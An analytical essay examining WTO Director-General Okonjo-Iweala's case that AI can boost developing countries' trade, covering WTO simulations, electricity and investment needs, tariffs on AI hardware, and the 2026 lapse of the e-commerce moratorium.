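The WTO's first estimates of AI's effect on trade were much smaller. In *Trading with Intelligence*, its economists compared two scenarios. In "global synergy", every region adopts AI and productivity grows strongly, which adds almost 14 percentage points to world trade growth by 2040. In "tech divergence", adoption is uneven and productivity grows slowly, which adds just under 7 points.

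A year later the range was 34 to 37 per cent, which Okonjo-Iweala rounds up to nearly 40. In a note, the WTO attributes the increase to additional cuts in trade costs, a fast-growing AI services sector whose output is easy to trade, and higher productivity growth. The last reason is puzzling, because the WTO says in the same note that the 2024 figure came from a scenario with larger productivity gains. The two figures are also not strictly comparable, because the WTO expressed the first in percentage points of growth and the second as a percentage of the trade it expected without AI.

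In the earlier global synergy scenario, low-income economies' trade grew by an extra 18.1 percentage points, more than world trade as a whole. In the 2025 simulation, low-income economies gain less than high-income ones. Their trade grows by 24 to 32 per cent, compared with about 36 per cent for high-income economies in every scenario. One likely reason is that many poor countries export mainly primary inputs, trade in which grows by only 10 per cent, while trade in digitally deliverable services grows by about 40 per cent.

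In both simulations, poor countries' prospects vary a great deal between scenarios, while rich countries' hardly change. This agrees with Okonjo-Iweala's argument but is weak evidence for it, because the economists chose how far poor countries would catch up. In an earlier simulation, reported in *The long-run impact of digitalization on trade patterns*, Bekkers, Kalachyhin and Teh (2025) also assumed larger productivity gains and trade-cost cuts for low-income economies. They found that low-income and lower-middle-income economies' share of world trade would reach 10.6 per cent instead of 8.2.

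Published criticism has mostly been about politics. Kanth reported that unnamed people thought the 2024 study made some "tall" claims, but they did not discuss the model.

### How far to trust the numbers

In these scenarios, the economists assume that poor countries halve the infrastructure gap, but they do not subtract the cost of the cables, power stations and training. For the country with US$2,000 per person, moving from technology divergence to policy catch-up is worth about US$68 per person a year by 2040, before subtracting those costs.

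The estimate of AI's effect on productivity is much less certain than the results suggest. The economists used the same average productivity effect in every scenario, so their range of 12 to 13 per cent for the gain in world GDP reflects only different degrees of catch-up and different kinds of AI. The WTO cites other estimates that vary far more. Work by the economist Daron Acemoglu puts the effect at 0.07 percentage points a year, which is about a tenth of the WTO's figure and would compound to 1 per cent by 2040. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, projected 1.25 points a year worldwide up to 2033. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be too low, because they left out AI's potential to speed up the discovery of new ideas.

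All of these estimates date from 2023 or 2024, and AI has become far more capable since. The best systems now do much of the difficult work that the WTO classed as advanced. That makes the lowest estimates harder to defend, but also makes technology divergence, the scenario with advanced AI, more plausible. The world could gain more than the WTO projected while poor countries get a smaller share.

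*AI Meets Trade*, a newer study by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), also projects larger gains for richer countries. It estimates that AI would add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person over ten years. The study covers the G20 and the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

The simulation calculates each sector's productivity gain by multiplying three numbers: how much AI improves performance on a task, the share of tasks it can help with, and the increase in the share of firms using it. The first is set at 30 per cent, based on experiments. If AI can help with 40 per cent of tasks and adoption rises by 30 percentage points, productivity rises by 3.6 per cent over the decade. If adoption rises by only 10 points, the gain is 1.2 per cent. The simulation projects adoption from current use, skills, infrastructure and how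 earlier technologies spread, and does not assume that lagging countries catch up.

Filippucci and colleagues also asked what would happen to a country that did not adopt AI while all others did. Its imports would become cheaper, but its exporters would lose sales to more productive competitors, so its people would not necessarily be much better off. This supports Okonjo-Iweala's view that countries need to use AI themselves. Countries may also learn from the firms they buy from, which supports her case for trade. If that effect is strong, it could triple AI's productivity gains in some Latin American countries.

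Their study casts some doubt on the WTO's figures, though. They left out AI's effect on trade costs because they found no systematic evidence of its size, whereas the WTO attributes half of its projected trade growth to that effect. They published no results for countries outside the OECD and the G20, so they do not test the 8 per cent figure directly. But that figure implies about half a percentage point of extra growth a year in the world's poorest economies, which looks high when some OECD or G20 countries gain only 0.1 points.

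## What she asks for: electricity, connectivity, skills, compute and open trade

Okonjo-Iweala asks African governments to start with reliable electricity, because internet access depends on it and people need the internet to learn to use AI. She looks to investors more than aid donors for the money. She also wants trade to stay open, since most countries have to import both the equipment and the AI.

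### Electricity

She set out these priorities in Abuja on 14 January 2025, at a graduation ceremony of the African University of Science and Technology, which she helped found. She said that power cuts might be the biggest obstacle to internet access and AI adoption in Nigeria and other African countries, according to a report in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard (Ujah, 2025). Because renewable energy had become more affordable, she proposed that every workplace, household and place of learning "that is able" should try to generate its own power. The university was already studying hydro and solar power for its campus. She said it needed to raise 200 million naira (then about US$130,000).

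This advice is attractive mainly because a campus that installs solar panels doesn't have to wait for the government to repair the national grid. But the words "that is able" exclude everyone who cannot afford panels. If universities and large firms buy less from the grid, the electricity company also has less money to maintain it for everyone else. The advice could therefore help a country's best institutions use AI while its small shops and village schools fall further behind.

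A month later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Okonjo-Iweala said that about 600 million Africans have no electricity and that Africa will not succeed in adopting AI unless it builds basic infrastructure faster (The Ghana Report's *Africa must close investment and infrastructure gaps to harness AI's full potential*). She told African governments to reduce their countries' internal costs and the bureaucracy that investors face.

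### Internet access, skills and regulation

In Abuja she said internet penetration in Nigeria had fallen from 48 per cent to 43 per cent in the year to March 2024, according to TheCable's *Nigeria must be proactive to reap major rewards from AI, says Okonjo-Iweala*. A country's digital divide can widen even before AI adds to it. She asked for investment in "basic infrastructure, first and foremost", as Sundiata Post reported, and then in regulation, digital literacy, training for young people and better conditions for business.

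Okonjo-Iweala argued for regulation partly because many African economies depend on foreign companies for AI tools, which she said raises concerns about privacy and about a country's control over its own data. She wanted strong oversight and ethical guidelines that suit local conditions.

Some governments pass laws for this purpose that require companies to keep data inside the country. WTO staff warn that this requirement, known as data localisation, can cut people off from AI tools. *Trading with Intelligence* cites an estimate that world GDP would fall by 5 per cent and exports by 10 per cent if every economy fully restricted its data flows, as Kanth reported. Hardly any government proposes to go that far. A government can also regulate what foreign companies do with data without making them store it locally, but it then needs regulators who can check on a company abroad.

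To show how far Africa has to go, Okonjo-Iweala said "we score 0.34" on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which rates economies from 0 to 1 on infrastructure, skills, innovation, policy and regulation. She had just mentioned "Nigeria and other sub-Saharan African nations", so "we" could mean Nigeria or the region, but not every African country scores 0.34.

She also quoted two forecasts of what AI could bring, and neither is strong evidence. The first, from the consultancy PwC, was that AI could add up to US$15.7 trillion, or about 15 per cent, to the world economy by 2030. PwC published that figure in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out, though TheCable calls the report recent.

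The other forecast, from the technology policy consultancy Access Partnership, was that AI could bring US$136 billion in benefits to Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and South Africa by 2030, according to BusinessDay. Nigeria would get 43 per cent of that, or about US$58 billion. Okonjo-Iweala compared the total with 13 per cent of the four countries' GDP in 2022. But the estimate adds up productivity gains, cost savings, time savings and extra revenue, which may count some benefits twice and would not all appear in GDP. None of the four is a low-income country, so the forecast provides little information about the places that worry her most.

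### Compute

Okonjo-Iweala does not seem to ask governments to invest in compute. There is no such request in the 2025 foreword, the CSIS interview, or press reports of the Abuja and Paris speeches. In the foreword she asks for "access for all to AI tools", which a country can get by buying them from abroad. In Paris she said she hoped that "AI investments will come to us", which could include data centres, but she was talking about private investors.

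WTO staff come closer than Okonjo-Iweala to asking for compute. They write that more inclusive AI development would require more investment in the energy and digital infrastructure behind it. They also note that data centres already use 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Okonjo-Iweala's priorities are closer to those of Gill, who sees no need for big data centres, than to those of Schellekens.

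Her advice to generate renewable power locally would work much better for a campus, which needs less power at night, than for a large data centre, which runs around the clock. If solar panels produce, on average, a fifth of their maximum output, a data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts, as large AI data centres do, would need 500 megawatts of panels and enough batteries to last until morning. Hydropower would work better for a data centre, but only near a suitable river.

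A university could still run some AI on its own power. A server with eight advanced AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so about 50 kilowatts of solar panels, with batteries, could supply it. Students could then use an open-weight model without relying on a foreign company. But the server would probably cost more than the US$130,000 that the university in Abuja was trying to raise for electricity.

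Countries could also share data centres. At Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that one in Kenya could serve several East African countries, according to GZERO Media's *Africa's AI future* (2026). He added that governments could attract investors by moving their own work to the cloud. Smith has an interest in this because Microsoft sells cloud services, but one busy data centre costs less to run than several half-empty ones. The countries that shared it would still depend on a foreign owner and a foreign government, which is close to what Okonjo-Iweala warned about in Abuja.

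### Who would pay

On the same Davos panel, Strive Masiyiwa, founder of the African technology company Cassava, said that Africa's real challenge was investment, and that the continent would turn to China if the West did not invest. In a lecture in Zaria, Nigeria, that month, Okonjo-Iweala said Africa should present itself as an attractive place for investment and trade and stop pleading for shrinking aid (Ahmadu Bello University's *Africa must not be a supplicant for shrinking pool of aid* (2026)).

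The WTO has little money to offer. In the 2025 foreword, Okonjo-Iweala points to the US$50 million Women Exporters in the Digital Economy (WEIDE) Fund, which the Secretariat set up with the International Trade Centre, a joint agency of the WTO and the UN. The fund helps women in developing countries use digital tools to trade more. She also mentions Digital Trade for Africa, a project with the World Bank that helps governments with digital infrastructure, regulation and skills. She adds that a similar project is planned for Latin America and the Caribbean.

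These programmes may work well for the people they reach, but they cannot pay for electricity. The WEIDE Fund would come to about eight cents each if it were divided among 600 million Africans. Connecting them would cost US$60 billion even at only US$100 per person, which is 1,200 times the size of the fund.

That is still less than a tenth of what the biggest American AI companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2026. The world could afford it, but companies invest where they expect a profit, and they are unlikely to make one from people too poor to have electricity. Less bureaucracy would do far more to attract investors to profitable projects, such as a data centre in Nairobi, than to a power line for a poor village. The power line would need a subsidy, and Okonjo-Iweala's advice to look beyond aid leaves African governments to pay most of it.

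Okonjo-Iweala supports the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, under which governments would remove unnecessary licensing requirements and other obstacles to foreign investment. She told CSIS that 129 countries belonged to it and that she was "a big fan". But some WTO members distrust agreements that cover only part of the membership, and this one had still not been added to WTO rules in October 2026.

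### Cheaper hardware

Many poor countries could make AI equipment cheaper by cutting their own tariffs. WTO staff found that bound tariffs on AI-enabling goods reach 45 per cent in some low-income economies. A bound tariff is the rate a government has promised not to exceed, and governments often charge less. A government that charged the full 45 per cent would raise the price of a US$10,000 server to US$14,500. If it charged only 5 per cent, lowering the bound tariff would not make the server cheaper, but it would assure buyers that the rate could not suddenly jump.

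The staff recommend that more countries join the Information Technology Agreement, whose participants abolish tariffs on computers, semiconductors and many other technology products. They also recommend that members promise to open their services markets further. Both steps could make AI cheaper, although governments that abolish tariffs lose the revenue. The staff accept that such promises have to match what each country can manage.

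Poor countries have no control over some of the other barriers. Governments had nearly 500 quantitative restrictions (such as bans, quotas and licensing requirements) on AI-related goods in 2024, up from 130 in 2012, according to the WTO press release on eTrade for all. High-income and upper-middle-income economies drove the increase. The count does not show how much trade each measure stops, but a poor country that abolishes its tariff on advanced chips still cannot buy them if the exporting country refuses a licence. The Information Technology Agreement would not solve this, because it covers tariffs.

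Some evidence suggests that trade helps AI knowledge spread. WTO staff found that when trade in digitally deliverable services between two countries is 10 per cent higher, AI patents in one cite those in the other 2.6 per cent more often. The link may partly run the other way, though, because countries with strong technology industries have more to sell each other and more patents to cite. Patents are also a poor measure of what a country with very little AI research learns from trade.

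### The end of the moratorium

Since many countries buy AI as an online service, customs duties on digital imports could matter as much to them as tariffs on chips. WTO members agreed in 1998 not to charge such duties, an agreement known as the e-commerce moratorium. They renewed it roughly every two years until they failed to extend it at Yaoundé, but never agreed on what counted as an "electronic transmission".

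*A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), a report for a think tank called the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes competing interpretations of what the moratorium covered. Some developing countries argued that it covered only the signal, so they could still tax a film or program the signal carried. Others have read it as covering products that people used to buy in physical form, such as books and music. On the broadest reading, it covered everything sent online, which would include a subscription to a foreign AI model.

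The moratorium was a political commitment that no country could enforce through a WTO dispute. Even so, no member charged duties on electronic transmissions while it was in force. Jose thinks practical difficulties probably did more to prevent such duties than the commitment did. Indonesia went furthest, creating a customs category for software and other digital goods in 2018, but it set the rate at zero.

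At Yaoundé in March 2026, the United States first wanted to make the moratorium permanent, while India and South Africa wanted it to expire. All three softened their positions, and the final dispute was over how long to extend it. The United States was ready to accept an extension to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Türkiye would agree to only two years. The moratorium expired on 30 March, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

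Okonjo-Iweala played down the failure, telling journalists that "this is not the first time that the moratorium has lapsed" (Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals*). It had also lapsed in 1999 and 2003, but Jose points out that both lapses happened because ministerial conferences collapsed over other issues. In Yaoundé members disagreed about the moratorium itself, which makes this lapse more serious than she suggested.

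In May Türkiye said it would no longer oppose a temporary extension of the moratorium, but Brazil still objected (Geneva Watch, *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting*, 2026). Brazil does not oppose duty-free digital trade as such, since in August it enacted an agreement that bans customs duties on digital trade among four members of the South American bloc Mercosur (Fonseca, *Brazil Enacts Mercosur E-commerce Agreement Into Law*, 2026). The WTO's General Council, which handles its business between ministerial conferences, met again on 5 and 6 October and made no decision on the lapsed moratorium (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

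Meanwhile, 23 WTO members agreed in May not to charge one another duties on electronic transmissions. Another 67 are putting into effect an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that permanently bans these duties among them. The United States has also got several countries to promise never to charge them, in bilateral deals made under the threat of higher tariffs on other trade. A poor country may have less say in such a deal than at the WTO, where its consent counts as much as America's.

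Okonjo-Iweala supports the 67-member e-commerce agreement and agreed to act as its depositary, the official who receives and keeps countries' ratifications. India and Pakistan questioned her role in July because the full membership has not accepted the agreement into WTO rules. She replied that she was complying with international law and that WTO rules did not prevent her from acting as depositary, Trade β Blog reported in *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October the United States said she had no authority to take the role, and the European Union defended her (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'*, 2026).

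### Keeping the power to tax

Some developing countries want to keep the option of charging these duties. They used to collect tariffs on imported books and films that people now download, and they would also like revenue from the digital services that foreign companies sell them. Some also want to protect young local technology firms. Rich countries can subsidize their firms, but a duty on foreign competitors may be the only protection a government with little money can afford.

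They also worry about losing the power to regulate. Many have made few commitments at the WTO to open their markets to services that foreign companies deliver online. They fear that other countries could use a broad moratorium to argue that they had opened those markets anyway.

Supporters of the moratorium answer that the revenue would be small and that the duties would raise costs for every local business that relies on digital tools. Customs officers would also struggle to decide what an online service was worth, where it came from and when it entered the country. Supporters prefer consumption taxes, which apply equally to foreign and local sellers. But Jose notes that many poor countries have weak tax systems. International talks on taxing large digital companies have stalled, and the United States has threatened trade measures against countries that tax these companies on their own.

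Okonjo-Iweala told CSIS that members should restore the moratorium because it gives businesses more certainty and allows time to write fuller rules for digital trade. That is a reasonable answer on cost, but it does not address the loss of revenue or regulatory power.

The case against duties on AI is fairly strong. Firms in poorer countries already use AI less than firms in richer countries, and a duty would make foreign tools more expensive for them. Few of these countries have an AI model of their own to protect, although some have firms that build apps on foreign models. A permanent ban on duties is harder to justify, because nobody knows how much of these countries' spending will eventually go to foreign AI companies. Extending the ban for two years, as Brazil proposed, would keep duties off for now and let governments reconsider later.

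### Whether AI distracts the WTO

Other critics think the WTO should spend less time on AI. In November 2024 an unnamed African former chair of the General Council told Kanth that AI and climate change belonged to UN bodies, and that Okonjo-Iweala's preoccupation with them drew attention away from the WTO's core issues.

Okonjo-Iweala's remarks to CSIS serve as a reply, though she did not address that critic. She said the WTO had to be fit for a future "that is AI and fast changing" or it would fall further behind. AI-enabling goods now account for nearly half the growth in world goods trade, so it would be hard for a trade organisation to ignore them.

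The critic's point is stronger for the poorest countries, which sell mostly farm products and minerals and might gain more from progress in the WTO's talks on agriculture. But in Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026), Peter Ungphakorn blames the lack of progress on governments that are too preoccupied with wars, energy prices and changing tariffs to make concessions. They would probably be just as unwilling if the Secretariat stopped studying AI.

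Several small delegations, however, complained in October that they could not keep up with the meetings on WTO reform alone. If members start negotiating on AI as well, the countries that Okonjo-Iweala most wants to help will find it hardest to take part.
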